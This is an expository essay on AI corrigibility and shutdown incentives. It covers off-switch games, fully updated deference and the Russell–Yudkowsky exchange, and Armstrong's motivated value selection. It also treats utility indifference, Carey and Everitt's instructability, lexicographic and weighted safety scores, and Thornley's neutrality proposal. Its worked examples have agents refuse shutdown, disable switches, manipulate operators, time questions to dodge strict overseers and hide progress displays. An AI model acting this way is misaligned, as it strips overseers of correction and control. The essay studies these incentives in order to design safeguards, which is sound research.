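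The theorems of Hadfield-Menell et al. and Milli et al. still hold, but they do not apply to these systems. They assume that the robot's beliefs about human preferences are correct given the evidence, which is false for a system with the wrong formula. More data cannot fix the error, because every recommendation goes through the same faulty formula. Carey expects similar problems from a wrong prior or discount rate.

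The payoffs in the games are invented, and they affect how bad the outcome is. With these payoffs, the human does better with the first kind of system than with none as long as fewer than about 5.9% of systems have the fault. A crude sign error would be easy to find, because a faulty system disregards the safe recommendation in the first test. Errors that matter only in rare situations are harder to catch, but Carey's main argument doesn't require them to be common. He argues that a shutdown button is for cases where every other safeguard has failed, so it should not rely on the prior, the reward function and the model of people all being correct. He therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately.

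### A job unlike the record

One common error is to assume that the next job is like the previous ones, and an agent can make some allowance for it. After 100 clean jobs, the records agent puts the probability of harm at 1/102, or 1.0%. Deferring is then worth 0.23 points less than carrying on, so the agent refuses a shutdown request. But this estimate assumes that the current job is of the same kind as the 100 in the record. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is not, perhaps because the company has changed its database, and that an unfamiliar job is as likely to be harmful as harmless. The probability of harm is then

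$$0.95 \times \frac{1}{102} + 0.05 \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.034$$

This is above the 1.8% threshold, and deferring is now worth 0.44 points more than carrying on. If the operator asks for shutdown, the probability of harm rises to 39%, above the 25% at which the agent should stop. Without the allowance for unfamiliar jobs, the same request would have raised it only to 15%. The request also raises the chance that the job is unlike those on record from 5% to 30%, so the agent can take the operator's objection as a sign that something has changed.

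A smaller allowance would also work, since after 100 clean jobs a 1.7% chance of an unfamiliar job is enough for the agent to gain by deferring. With the full 5%, it would defer however many clean jobs it completed, because unfamiliar jobs alone contribute a 2.5% probability of harm. This holds only while the agent keeps the allowance at 5%. If every job turns out to be familiar, the company loses 0.23 points per job through needless stops, which is small compared with the 30-point losses that deferring guards against.

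The calculation also assumes that the operator is as good at recognising harm in unfamiliar jobs as in familiar ones. If she catches only half of the unfamiliar harmful jobs, deferring is still worth 0.14 points more than carrying on. If she catches only a quarter, the agent does slightly better by ignoring her. The designers therefore also need to consider whether the operator can see what has changed in unfamiliar jobs, where the agent's own record is least useful.

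The allowance cannot fix a system like Carey's, because an agent with the wrong sign in its formula would count the harm as a benefit, and the added uncertainty would make it more inclined to continue.

### Signs that a designer can look for

Some errors show up in how often the operator uses the switch. Suppose the designers expect her to stop 5% of harmless jobs. In a hundred such jobs, no stops, or twelve or more, would each happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Too few stops may mean that she does not know how to use the switch, and too many may mean that she sees a problem the agent does not. The designers can find out by asking her and checking some of the jobs independently.

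If an operator's apparently needless stops are random mistakes, they should be spread across all kinds of job. Suppose five in a row involve payroll folders, which appear in only one job in ten. The probability of that happening at random is 1 in 100,000, so the agent has probably left out something about payroll. Milli and colleagues test for missing features by looking for a related sign in the first few orders.

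Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred reward functions carefully before relying on them. One way is to repeat the inference with a slightly different discount factor or a different assumption about what the operator believes shutdown does. If the estimated probability of harm changes from 1% to 3%, the agent's decision to override the operator depends more on that assumption than on the evidence. The designers should then collect other kinds of data or have the agent defer to the operator.

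For errors like Carey's, the designers can check whether shutdown is the best choice under at least some of the preferences that the system considers possible. If it never is, no request will make the system stop. They should also press the switch during tests, because a system can predict people's actions perfectly and still not do what they ask. Carey describes a system that records a good action and a bad one under the same name, and performs the bad one whenever it chooses that name. While it watches a person repeatedly choose the good action, its predictions are always right, so it passes the test for missing features. It then performs the bad action indefinitely, which means that it never shuts down if shutting down was the good action.

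Influence is harder to detect, because a persuaded operator may honestly report that she is satisfied. Carroll and colleagues define it by comparing the person's judgements with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. A company could approximate this comparison by assigning similar jobs to two groups of operators, giving one group the agent's messages and the other only the raw progress data. If the first group stops fewer harmful jobs, the messages are weakening supervision, even if everyone in that group says the messages are helpful.

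## What happens to deference as the system learns

An agent can stop deferring without making any of these errors, as the records agent did after 54 clean jobs. According to Wängberg and colleagues, deference depends on how confident the agent is that it will decide correctly and how confident it is that the human will. Learning about people raises the agent's confidence in itself but may not raise its confidence in them. If deference rests on uncertainty, it may therefore end once the agent has learned all it expects to learn, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

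### A better option than shutting down

The name "problem of fully updated deference" comes from an Arbital article of that title by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He starts from the proposal that people order a shutdown because they know something about the system's goal that it doesn't, and that the system should accept for the same reason.

In his example, the system gives each of three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, a one-third probability of being the right one. No outcome is close to optimal under all three. The system also believes that people know which function is right, at least in the sense that what they would do if left alone scores fairly well under it. It starts to optimise mostly for $U_1$, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that $U_1$ is wrong, which leaves $U_2$ and $U_3$ at 50% each.

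Yudkowsky gives no scores, so suppose the system can score 100 under any one function but then scores 0 under the others. It can also score 50 under both $U_2$ and $U_3$ by splitting its effort. People left alone would score 60 under whichever function is right.

| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Keep optimising $U_1$ | 0 |
| Switch to $U_2$, or to $U_3$ | 50 |
| Split the effort between $U_2$ and $U_3$ | 50 |
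| Shut down and let people carry on | 60 |

Shutdown is best here even though the system believes people are much worse than it is at getting what they want. In general, let $m$ be the outcome the system would reach by optimising the average of the two functions, and let $v_2$ and $v_3$ be the outcomes people would reach if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were right. The system prefers shutdown to splitting its effort if

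$$\tfrac12 U_2(m) + \tfrac12 U_3(m) < \tfrac12 U_2(v_2) + \tfrac12 U_3(v_3)$$

The system is more likely to have reason to defer to people when it is unsure among many different functions that might describe their preferences. With ten left instead of two, splitting its effort would score only 10 under each, so people would only have to do better than 10. But if the only possibilities are that paperclips are good and that staples are good, the system may have no reason to defer, because a universe filled half with each probably scores better than anything people would plausibly do.

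The proposal works so far, but the system could also prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then optimise that one. If it identifies the right function 95% of the time and the delay loses 5 points, this option is worth 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90 points. It beats shutdown whenever the system identifies the right function more than 65% of the time.

The argument needs these premises:

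1. People's behaviour reveals which utility function is right.
2. The system can go on observing that behaviour if it stays on, and it doesn't lose much by preventing shutdown.
3. Once it has learned what it can, it will serve the right function, as it sees it, better than people would on their own.
4. It acts on the average of whatever possibilities the evidence can't separate.
5. That average is far from what people want.
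6. It can predict all this in advance.

The case for deference assumes that people's behaviour reveals their preferences, since otherwise the system would learn nothing from a shutdown request. Yudkowsky uses this assumption to rule out an obvious repair, convincing the system that it can't learn any more by watching people. If their behaviour is uninformative because their actions are fairly good under every function the system still considers possible, the system can probably do something even better under all of them. If their behaviour is unrelated to the right function, the system has no reason to defer to them.

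The premise about prediction makes this a problem for systems that are still learning. In the example, the system doesn't know whether it will settle on $U_2$ or $U_3$, but it knows that it will score about 90 by staying on and 60 by shutting down, which is enough to make it resist shutdown now. Yudkowsky thinks that even a system that reasons less well than people might work this out.

He adds that the same incentive applies to the prior. A system that expects to learn the right answer from its current prior will resist people who want to change that prior, much as a system with a fixed goal resists changes to its goal.

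### An audit instead of an operator

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that if the robot had sources of information other than the human's decision, it might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

Suppose the records agent puts the probability of harm at 10% and can run its own audit of the job. The audit loses 0.2 points in delay, detects 98% of harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the agent disables the switch and follows the audit, it can expect

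$$0.9 \times 0.99 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 0.02 \times 30 - 0.2 = 8.65$$

Deferring to the operator is worth 8.25, which is less than the agent can get without her. Running the audit with the switch still working doesn't help, because the agent doesn't need the operator's decision after either result. A clean result lowers the probability of harm to 0.2%, and the agent then prefers to carry on regardless. A flag raises the probability to 92%, and the agent then prefers to shut itself down.

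The audit has to be very accurate for this to happen. If it detected only 80% of harmful jobs and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, the probability of harm would be 2.3% after a clean result and 64% after a flag. The agent gains by deferring at both probabilities, so it would defer whatever the audit found and would gain nothing by running it.

An agent can also learn everything possible from its record and still need the operator. Suppose 5% of jobs are harmful because another team sometimes writes to the old database. A long and complete record then brings the agent's estimate close to 5%, where deferring is worth about 0.9 points more than carrying on, and the estimate stays there. As long as only the operator can find out what the other team is doing today, the agent still has reason to defer, however much it learns about how often jobs are harmful. Yudkowsky's argument applies once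 the system can find out for itself what the human knows. That is a strong assumption in the database example, but a weaker one for a system that can read every message in the company.

### Whether the refusal is a mistake

One reply to the worked example is that it assumes a bad prior. People's utility functions in the example correspond to $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$ but are not identical to them, so the system gives no probability to the function that people really have. Nobody who favours uncertain goals would choose such a prior. Suppose instead that one of the three is exactly what people want. The system refuses shutdown because it expects to score 90 where people would score 60. If that expectation is correct, people lose 30 points by their own standard when they switch the system off. Otherwise, the system has made an error, and more capable systems should make fewer errors.

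The off-switch game supports this reply. In the game, the robot can propose "stay on, learn, then act" as its action. A rational human who knows that this is worth 30 points more than shutdown won't press the switch, so the robot loses nothing by leaving it connected. A conflict arises only if people press the switch when the system is sure they shouldn't. In that case, either they are making a mistake or the system's model of them is wrong. A system that doesn't allow for errors in its model will always conclude that the people are mistaken.

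For the same reason, greater capability doesn't fix every error. A system that reasons better will correct a wrong belief about the database, but if it has a wrong prior or Carey's sign error, it will only pursue the wrong goal more thoroughly, and by its own standards it isn't making a mistake.

The reply therefore answers the example but leaves the designers with a hard task. They need a prior and a model of human behaviour that would lead to the right preferences given unlimited data. Many people became interested in corrigibility because they doubted that anyone could specify these correctly and wanted a safeguard that would work even if no one did. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about utility is not that safeguard, at least once the system has learned all it can. Uncertainty may still be useful before then, because a system with a lot left to learn may defer for as long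 as people need it to, and designers could use that time to improve the prior and the model.

Other researchers see nothing to fix if the procedure is right. One commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, would be content for such a system to maximise expected utility and prevent people from shutting it down, if the practical difficulties of building it vanished. He calls the result aligned but not corrigible. A patient system would also have good reason to learn thoroughly before acting. If it expects to act for a billion years, a thousand years of study takes only a millionth of that time.

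Yudkowsky agrees with much of this. If designers knew how to write a prior that reliably led to human values, he says, they could tell the system to improve itself as fast as it could. He thinks that writing such a prior is probably much easier than writing human values directly, but that every formal proposal up to 2017 had failed. He disagrees about what a system does when its prior is wrong. He wants it to conclude from a shutdown attempt that its own reasoning will go wrong even after it takes the attempt into account, and that people will do better.

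It is hard to see how a system could believe this, because any evidence that its reasoning is flawed is also evidence it can use in its reasoning. Yudkowsky compares the difficulty to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, who predicts people extremely well, tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. Some unusual decision theories can represent that situation, but he doesn't claim that any of them produces a system that accepts shutdown.

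### Russell and Yudkowsky on the same example

Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), developed much of the work on assistance games. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander tried to get supporters and critics of this work to answer each other. He explains the problem with a system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its builders point out that if it lets them switch it off, they will build a good world with plenty of that colour in it, whereas the system might pick the wrong colour. The system asks them what their favourite colour is, and they say red. It no longer risks picking the wrong colour, so it kills them and makes red paperclips.

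Russell objected mainly that this system is certain of something terrible, which could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except paperclips in one of three colours. He argued that a properly designed system would start with a weak prior and converge gradually. In the meantime it would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. Yudkowsky answered that a system stops exploring well before it is certain, once it no longer expects more evidence to be worth the effort of collecting. It then acts on the average of the possibilities that remain. He expects that average to be far from human values for any rule that anyone knows how to state.

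They also disagreed about small errors. Alexander wrote that the argument would still apply if the system's final utility function were only 0.1% different from people's. Russell replied that people would then get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided. The two claims are compatible, because a system can refuse to shut down and still do people a great deal of good. But Russell treats the 0.1% as a difference in results, which assumes that the error does little damage. Skalse and Abate's work on discount factors suggests that a small error in the assumptions need not produce a small error in the results.

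Russell also modeled Yudkowsky's extra option in the off-switch game by making "do nothing, keep observing" the proposed action. If observing might do harm, for example because the robot is blocking a railway line, the robot has a reason to let the human decide. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell saw no problem with it. This is a good answer about the observing itself. The records agent, stopped halfway, might be locking people out of their files while it observes, and the operator could well know that when the agent doesn't. But Yudkowsky is worried about what the system does after it finishes observing. The value of the proposal includes that later action, and a system with the wrong utility function will get that value wrong.

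Part of the exchange was about whether learning preferences is progress. Alexander had written that it only moves the problem up a level, since someone still has to hard-code the rules for learning. Russell argued that someone asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number does more than move the problem if they write a square-root algorithm and prove it correct. Yudkowsky accepted that rules for learning are progress towards what Alexander calls a sovereign, a system so good that nobody would want to stop it. He denied that they are progress towards a system that people can stop, because if one line of code were missing, the system wouldn't let them put it back.

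Alexander declined to judge between Russell and Yudkowsky, but thought that Yudkowsky's points hold if the system can end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct, and that Russell's hold otherwise. This seems right, and it makes the dispute more about priors than about deference. Russell treats a prior that excludes the truth as a mistake that a competent designer would avoid, while Yudkowsky treats it as the normal case.

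### Steering what the agent will learn

Both sides assume that a learning agent will seek the right answer, but some agents would instead seek one that suits their current values. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that an agent already has values while it is learning new ones. If it can predict how people will answer a question, its present values may give it a reason not to ask, or to ask in a way that changes the answer. It could choose whom to ask, ask people when they are tired, phrase the question in a leading way or, in extreme cases, bribe or threaten them.

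He illustrates this with an agent that gives a 50% chance to each of two possible goals, baking cakes and causing deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth one point if that is the right goal. It can ask which goal is right before acting. An agent that judges its future actions by its current values counts each cake or death as half a point, because it gives each goal a 50% chance. If it asks, it is equally likely to make one cake or cause three deaths, so it expects 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1 point. If it causes three deaths without asking, it expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points, so it doesn't ask.

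The repair is to judge each future by the values that will be correct in that future. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. But suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't, its values stay at 50% each even though it can predict the answer, and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If it could make three cakes or one death instead, it would give up some utility to ask.

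A Bayesian agent can't treat facts this way, because if it knows what it will believe tomorrow, it believes it today. Armstrong requires the same of values and calls the rule conservation of expected ethics. For any utility function $u$, any action $a$ and any fact $h$,

$$E[P(u \text{ is correct} \mid h, a)] = P(u \text{ is correct} \mid h)$$

The agent can still learn, but no action can shift its values in a direction it can predict. Under this rule, the agent that expects to hear "cake" already values only cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

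Without the fact $h$, the rule would miss some incentives to avoid information. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier. It expects 1.5 from making whichever is easy. If a reliable source tells it that the right goal is the hard one, it will make only one and expects 1. Because cake and death are equally likely to be right, a rule about overall averages wouldn't detect the incentive to avoid the source. The full rule does, because it must also hold once the agent has learned which is easier.

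Assistance games satisfy the rule by construction, since θ is drawn before anyone acts and nothing the system does can change it. The danger comes from simpler designs in which people's answers define what is right. Suppose the records agent's designers program it to count a job as harmless if the operator on duty says so. The day operator approves 95% of jobs and the night operator 60%. Asking the day operator is worth 9.5 points to the agent and asking the night operator 6, so the agent holds its questions until morning, even if the night operator is the one who notices the damaged files. An agent that treated each answer as evidence about real harm would give less weight to approval from someone who approves almost everything. The agent in this example would still obey the off switch, but it waits to ask until the operator more likely to use the switch has gone home.

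Armstrong doubts that anyone knows how to build an agent that follows the full rule, so he also offers a cruder method, which extends utility indifference from shutdown to changes of values. When the agent switches from $u$ to $v$, its score becomes

$$v - E[v \mid \text{switch}] + E[u \mid \text{no switch}]$$

If the system expected 10 points under its old values and expects 4 under the new ones, it receives 6 points in compensation, so it gains nothing by blocking or causing the change.

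Armstrong's method makes the agent plan as though its present values would last forever. If it is offered 5 points now or 6 next week, it waits for the 6, even if it knows that its values will have changed by then and it won't collect them. It will also sacrifice anything it may value later to get a tiny gain now. It has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values, which is the weakness that Soares and colleagues found in indifference to shutdown. Armstrong states that the method doesn't address the bigger problem of making the agent converge on values that people would want.

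### Where the learning ends

In the long run, the agent's willingness to be switched off depends on whether it converges on the right human preferences, converges on the wrong ones, or remains uncertain because no data can determine which are right.

Suppose the records agent correctly converges on a 1% probability of harm. It then refuses shutdown requests. The company loses control of the agent but gets slightly more of what it wants, about 0.23 points more per job than with an agent that obeys. If people mind being ignored, an agent that has learned their preferences will already have counted that against refusing.

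Now suppose the agent converges on 1% when the correct figure is 10%, perhaps because nobody reports most of the harm. It refuses in the same way and gives the same reasons, but its policy of refusing now loses the company 2.25 points per job. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a later essay defending the institute's position, stresses that safeguards are needed when a system isn't fully aligned, which is also when it has an incentive to work against them.

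The company can't tell the two agents apart by asking them, since both are sincerely confident. If these were the only possibilities, the company should prefer an agent that always obeys whenever the chance of converging on the wrong values is above 1 in 11, because being wrong loses ten times as much as being right gains. Carey doubts that designers can make that chance small by adding more uncertainty. The system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which designers could only approximate. Their approximations would have to be free of bugs and suited to every future situation in which the system's values might be wrong.

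Staying uncertain often doesn't make an agent safer. Suppose the agent's job will erase some old drafts. Continuing is worth +10 if the company doesn't care about them and −30 if it does, but nobody there, including the operator, has ever thought about it. Her requests then carry no information about the drafts, so the agent stays unsure and never has a reason to defer to her. If it gives a 20% probability to the company's caring, it values continuing at 2 and carries on whatever she says. At 30%, it values continuing at −2 and shuts itself down without asking her. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some preferences can't be identified from behaviour, and these could leave an agent in this position.

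An agent's caution depends on how much it expects to learn. The post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* measures this by how far the agent's future beliefs are likely to differ from its present ones. For the records agent, the operator's decision provides about 0.62 bits of information about harm when the probability of harm is 50%, and 0.03 bits when it is 1%. The measure is imperfect, because at 1% the agent can still learn from her but does worse by deferring. According to the post, an agent's expected learning falls towards zero fairly quickly as it acts. By then, the agent needs to understand people's preferences well enough, though not perfectly. For example, a household robot that never works out the best cleaning schedule is fine if it cleans fairly regularly.

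A question can seem unanswerable only because nobody has asked it. The company has no view about the drafts today, but its legal team might form one in an afternoon. If there is a 20% chance that the company cares, knowing the answer first would be worth 8 points, compared with 2 for carrying on, so the agent should be willing to give up almost 6 points to pause and find out. If it wrongly assumes that nobody can answer the question, it will erase the drafts without asking.

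## How much of the decision to leave to inference

An agent that decides by inference alone obeys a shutdown request only if it concludes that it should. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) works out when that is good enough and what designers could require instead. In the paper's model, the agent first acts in a way that may affect the human. The human then asks for shutdown or doesn't, the agent decides whether to comply, and the system either shuts down or keeps running. The model separates the decision to comply from the shutdown because an agent may decide to stop after it has started other programs that it can't stop.

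An agent is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever stopping has the higher expected utility for the human, given what the human knows. It may also shut down when it doesn't need to.

### When inference alone is enough

Carey and Everitt prove that a system built to play an assistance game is shutdown aligned if four conditions hold:

1. The system knows the human's preferences from what it has observed.
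2. The system shuts down if and only if it decides to.
3. The human never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. The system knows everything the human has observed.

Knowing the preferences is the hardest condition to meet, because it requires justified certainty. A machine that sorts letters by postcode might come close, but the records agent does not, because nobody has thought about its old drafts.

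Requiring the system to control its own shutdown is more realistic, and engineers can often meet this requirement for a program on a single machine. The requirement is not met if the system has handed half the copying to programs on other servers. As written, it is also not met if the operator can pull the plug, but this is harmless because pulling the plug stops the system regardless of what it has decided.

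Real people almost always break the ban on needless requests. If they followed it, every request would prove that continuing was no better than stopping, and any agent that served the human would shut down. The records agent's operator breaks the ban by stopping 5% of harmless jobs. An operator who never asks for shutdown follows it, so the ban doesn't require the human to be good at catching harm.

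It is plausible that the agent observes everything the operator observes when she sees only a screen that the agent fills in. This condition fails as soon as a colleague tells her that another team is writing to the old database. One of the best reasons to have an off switch is that humans may know things the system doesn't, so the condition tends to fail where the switch is most useful.

A second theorem describes when a shutdown-aligned agent will also keep the human informed enough to make the right request, and will then obey that request. It assumes, among other things, that the agent remains uncertain about the human's values, whereas the first theorem requires the agent to know them. Carey and Everitt accept that both sets of assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

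### Good decisions without human control

Even when inference works, it can leave people with no control. Carey and Everitt illustrate this with a chatbot whose user may or may not value the conversation. The chatbot could manipulate the user and then do the opposite of what the user asks. If it has worked out what the user wants, it still stops whenever stopping is better, so it is shutdown aligned. But if the user comes to care simply about being obeyed, this behavior is worth −1 to the user, while shutting down is worth 0.

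They therefore propose a stricter standard, shutdown instructability, with three parts. Obedience means that the system shuts down if anyone asks it to, even when nobody normally would. Vigilance means that the human asks for shutdown whenever it is better given the information they have, and the system must act in a way that keeps them vigilant. Caution means that shutting down never leaves the human worse off on average than a neutral level of zero.

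A vigilant human can still miss harm. If 10% of jobs are harmful and the records agent's operator sees no sign of trouble, the probability of harm is only 1.2%, so she is right to let the job run. She would also count as vigilant if she stopped half of the harmless jobs, because the definition allows needless shutdown requests. Caution prevents a different problem, in which an agent makes itself indispensable by deleting the old archive before building the new one, giving even a vigilant operator good reason not to stop it.

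Carey and Everitt prove that any agent meeting this standard has an average value to the human of at least zero. They also prove that obedience and vigilance are necessary and sufficient for people whose preferences change to do at least as well as they would under shutdown, provided the change doesn't make them less vigilant. The guarantee allows some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good enough that a vigilant human would let it continue.

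The direct way to build such an agent is to have it do its task as well as it can while meeting all three requirements. However, vigilance and caution both depend on what is really good for the human. If designers could calculate that, they could build an agent to maximise it and would need shutdown requests much less. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects.

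Obedience doesn't depend on human values in this way, so it is the natural part of the decision to specify directly rather than leave to the agent's inference. Designers still have to define shutdown, because cutting the power may be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network and useless if it has passed its work to other agents.

### Making the agent indifferent to shutdown

Under utility indifference, the self-adjusting payment that Soares and colleagues tried, the agent plans as though nobody will ask it to stop. Suppose the records agent can hand part of its job to one of two helper programs. The faster one makes the job worth 10 but can't be stopped, and the slower one makes it worth 9 and stops on request. An indifferent agent picks the faster helper because the job is worth more that way if nobody asks it to stop.

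Causal indifference, a variant that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, has the agent plan for both cases. It scores each plan by adding the plan's value if someone imposes "no request" from outside to its value if someone imposes a request. If failing to stop when asked is worth −100, the fast helper scores 10 − 100 = −90 and the slow one scores 9 + 0 = 9, so the agent picks the slow helper, which it can stop. The variant also removes the incentive to manage the news by rigging the button to a coin toss, because in the imagined case without a request the coin still lands tails half the time.

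Carey and Everitt prove that each method can produce an agent with the properties they want, but in both proofs they assume that an indifferent agent leaves the human vigilant. Utility indifference also requires that the agent can still obey no matter what it did earlier, that a shutdown request is always possible, and that stopping does no harm on average. Even then, it guarantees obedience only in situations that actually arise, whereas causal indifference guarantees it in every situation, provided that some obedient policy exists.

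The assumption about vigilance hides a serious problem. Neither kind of agent tries to influence the request, so neither has a reason to help the human make a good one. Suppose the records agent loses 0.1 points by maintaining a progress display, and that without the display the operator catches only 20% of harmful jobs instead of 90%. A causally indifferent agent switches the display off, because it improves neither of the two cases the agent plans for. If 10% of jobs are harmful, the average value of the operator's supervised jobs falls from 8.25 to 6.15 points, even though the agent still obeys every request.

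### Ranking shutdown above the task

Designers can rank shutdown above the task instead of balancing the two. Benavoli and colleagues arrive at this by adding shutdown to their assistance game, so that every option combines a shutdown setting (on or off) with a way of doing the task. The human sends an instruction about shutdown along with their preferences. The system can keep things as they are, block a shutdown, cause one, or defer to the human.

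They want a system that never blocks a shutdown after being told to stop and never causes one after being told to carry on. They also want its preferences about the task to be independent of its preferences about shutdown, because an emergency stop should mean the same thing whatever the task is. If there are finitely many options and the preferences are consistent, this independence means the utility function is the sum of a score for the shutdown setting and a score for the task.

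Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a system can behave correctly for every task only if the score for the shutdown setting depends on the instruction. A fixed score that favors staying on makes the system block some shutdowns, and one that favors being off makes it cause some. The obvious solution is for the designers to build in a bonus for following the instruction and have the system learn only the task scores from people.

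It is hard to choose the size of the bonus. Suppose each job is worth 10 to the records agent and the bonus for obeying is 15. The agent stops if it has one job left, but with two jobs left it gets 20 by blocking the shutdown. A bonus of 1,000 is too small once there are more than 100 jobs. An infinite bonus is always large enough, but it makes the agent useless. Infinity plus 10 is no larger than infinity plus 2, so the agent can no longer tell a good way of doing the job from a bad one.

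Their answer is a lexicographic utility, under which the agent first compares options on whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. Mathematicians call such preferences non-Archimedean because no number of gains on the task can outweigh a failure to follow the instruction. The records agent would stop when told to, even with a million jobs left, but would still choose the best way to do each job while it was running.

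The rest of the model leaves much to inference. The system remains uncertain about the task scores and can learn several of them when people can't rank their options. To carry over their earlier results on deference, Benavoli and colleagues assume that human errors affect only the task level, because an instruction to shut down is simple enough for people to get right. This assumption is reasonable for a deliberate order, but it doesn't cover accidental or fake requests. Their simulations tested deference on tasks, not on shutdown.

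Strict ranking works badly when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" above its other instructions and so might refuse to drive out for coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier to rank first because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready to take over when an autopilot switches off. Their game also avoids the problem by letting the system choose the shutdown setting directly. If obeying were a matter of probability, a system with this ranking would give up the entire job to raise its chance of obeying from 99.9998% to 99.9999%.

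### Five separate scores

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses finite weights instead. The agent adds up five scores, from the most heavily weighted to the least:

1. deferring to the human
2. keeping the off switch as likely to work as before
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding large or irreversible effects
5. doing the task

The deference score is +1 if the agent proposes its action and waits, and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off. The task score is bounded, so large enough weights on the other scores always outweigh it. Suppose the task can be worth anything from −30 to 30, and the weights are 300 for deference, 135, 130 and 125 for the three other scores, and 1 for the task. Acting without waiting loses 2 × 300 = 600 points. Even if it moved every other score from its worst value to its best, it would gain only 135 + 260 + 125 + 60 = 580,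 so the agent waits.

Nayebi proves that, with suitable gaps between the weights, the best policy in a one-round game is always to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and do the task as well as those requirements allow. The game is a version of Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game, in which an ordinary assistant may avoid the human's veto because it knows something the human doesn't. Nayebi's agent waits regardless of what either side knows, because its reward for waiting doesn't depend on what it expects to learn.

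That independence has a drawback, because waiting helps only if the human decides well. Nayebi shows that an agent can accept correction and still harm people on average, and proves that this design has a value of at least zero if the human is vigilant and shutdown is safe. Suppose 80% of the records agent's jobs are harmful. Even when the operator sees no sign of trouble, the probability of harm is 30%, so a vigilant operator would stop every job. If she keeps letting jobs run when she sees no sign of trouble, an agent that always waits for her loses the company half a point per job. An agent that relied on inference would have shut itself down, but the waiting agent loses points if it does that.

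Designers would probably have to train the five scores, which introduces errors. Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation in one round is at most a constant times the size of the errors in the learned utility and in the agent's planning. Another theorem extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. However, the one-round limit depends on the largest error in any possible situation. With the weights above, an error of 0.01 in the deference score changes the total by 3 points, and a system that fails to recognise an unusual shutdown request could make a much larger error. The proof therefore reduces the problem to a well-known one, training a system that still behaves correctly in unfamiliar situations. Nayebi accepts this and regards it as progress, because gaps in the training data are easier to look for than hidden incentives.

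If an attacker can modify the agent freely, no general procedure can determine whether the modified agent will ever violate these requirements. But Nayebi shows that checking for violations over a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Agents that don't compare short runs with long ones

Elliott Thornley proved that agents will usually have a preference about whether their shutdown button is pressed, and he has proposed removing that preference. The agent would have preferences only between runs of equal length. It may prefer moving ten folders before a noon shutdown to moving nine, but it has no preference between any run that ends at noon and any run that ends at midnight. Improving one of those runs doesn't create a preference, so the proposal doesn't need the delicate balance that utility indifference requires.

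An agent with no preference between two options picks one at random, which might suggest that it would resist shutdown at random too. But real choices almost never fix how long a run will last. They only change the probabilities, and the agent can compare two plans by asking which is better for each possible length. Suppose an agent cares only about how many folders it moves, and that blocking the off switch takes the time needed to move one folder:

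| Plan | Folders if stopped early | Folders if it runs to the end | Chance of being stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 4 | 10 | 90% |
| Block the switch | 3 | 9 | 10% |

An agent that maximises the expected number of folders moved blocks the switch, because doing so raises that number from 4.6 to 8.4. Thornley's agent leaves the switch alone, because however long it runs, it moves one more folder than it would if it had blocked the switch. This holds even though the agent cares only about folders. Designers can therefore let it infer almost any preferences about the task, and a mistake in those preferences won't give it a reason to spend effort on avoiding shutdown.

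The agent won't spend effort on keeping the switch working either, because repairing a broken switch takes time and only changes how long the agent is likely to run. Soares and colleagues found the same weakness in utility indifference. An agent may also block a switch by accident, for example by filling the disk that the shutdown program needs.

To train such agents, Thornley proposed in 2024 giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and he and his co-authors later found that this worked in simple agents. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, used this kind of reward to train neural-network agents. They tested it in small grid worlds where agents collect coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. They scored each agent on how evenly it spread its choices over the possible lengths $l$, and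 on how well it did for the length it chose:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_l \Pr(l)\log_2 \Pr(l), \qquad \text{Usefulness} = \sum_l \Pr(l)\,\frac{E[\text{coins} \mid l]}{\text{best possible } E[\text{coins} \mid l]}$$

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

### What such an agent gives up

Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on this measure of usefulness and still do its job badly. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it and uses the extra time to collect more coins. An agent trained to be neutral presses it half the time. Both have perfect usefulness scores, because each collects as many coins as possible in the time it has. If the short game offers one coin and the long one 100, the ordinary agent collects 100 coins and the neutral one averages 50.5. The gap grows with every coin added to the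 long game.

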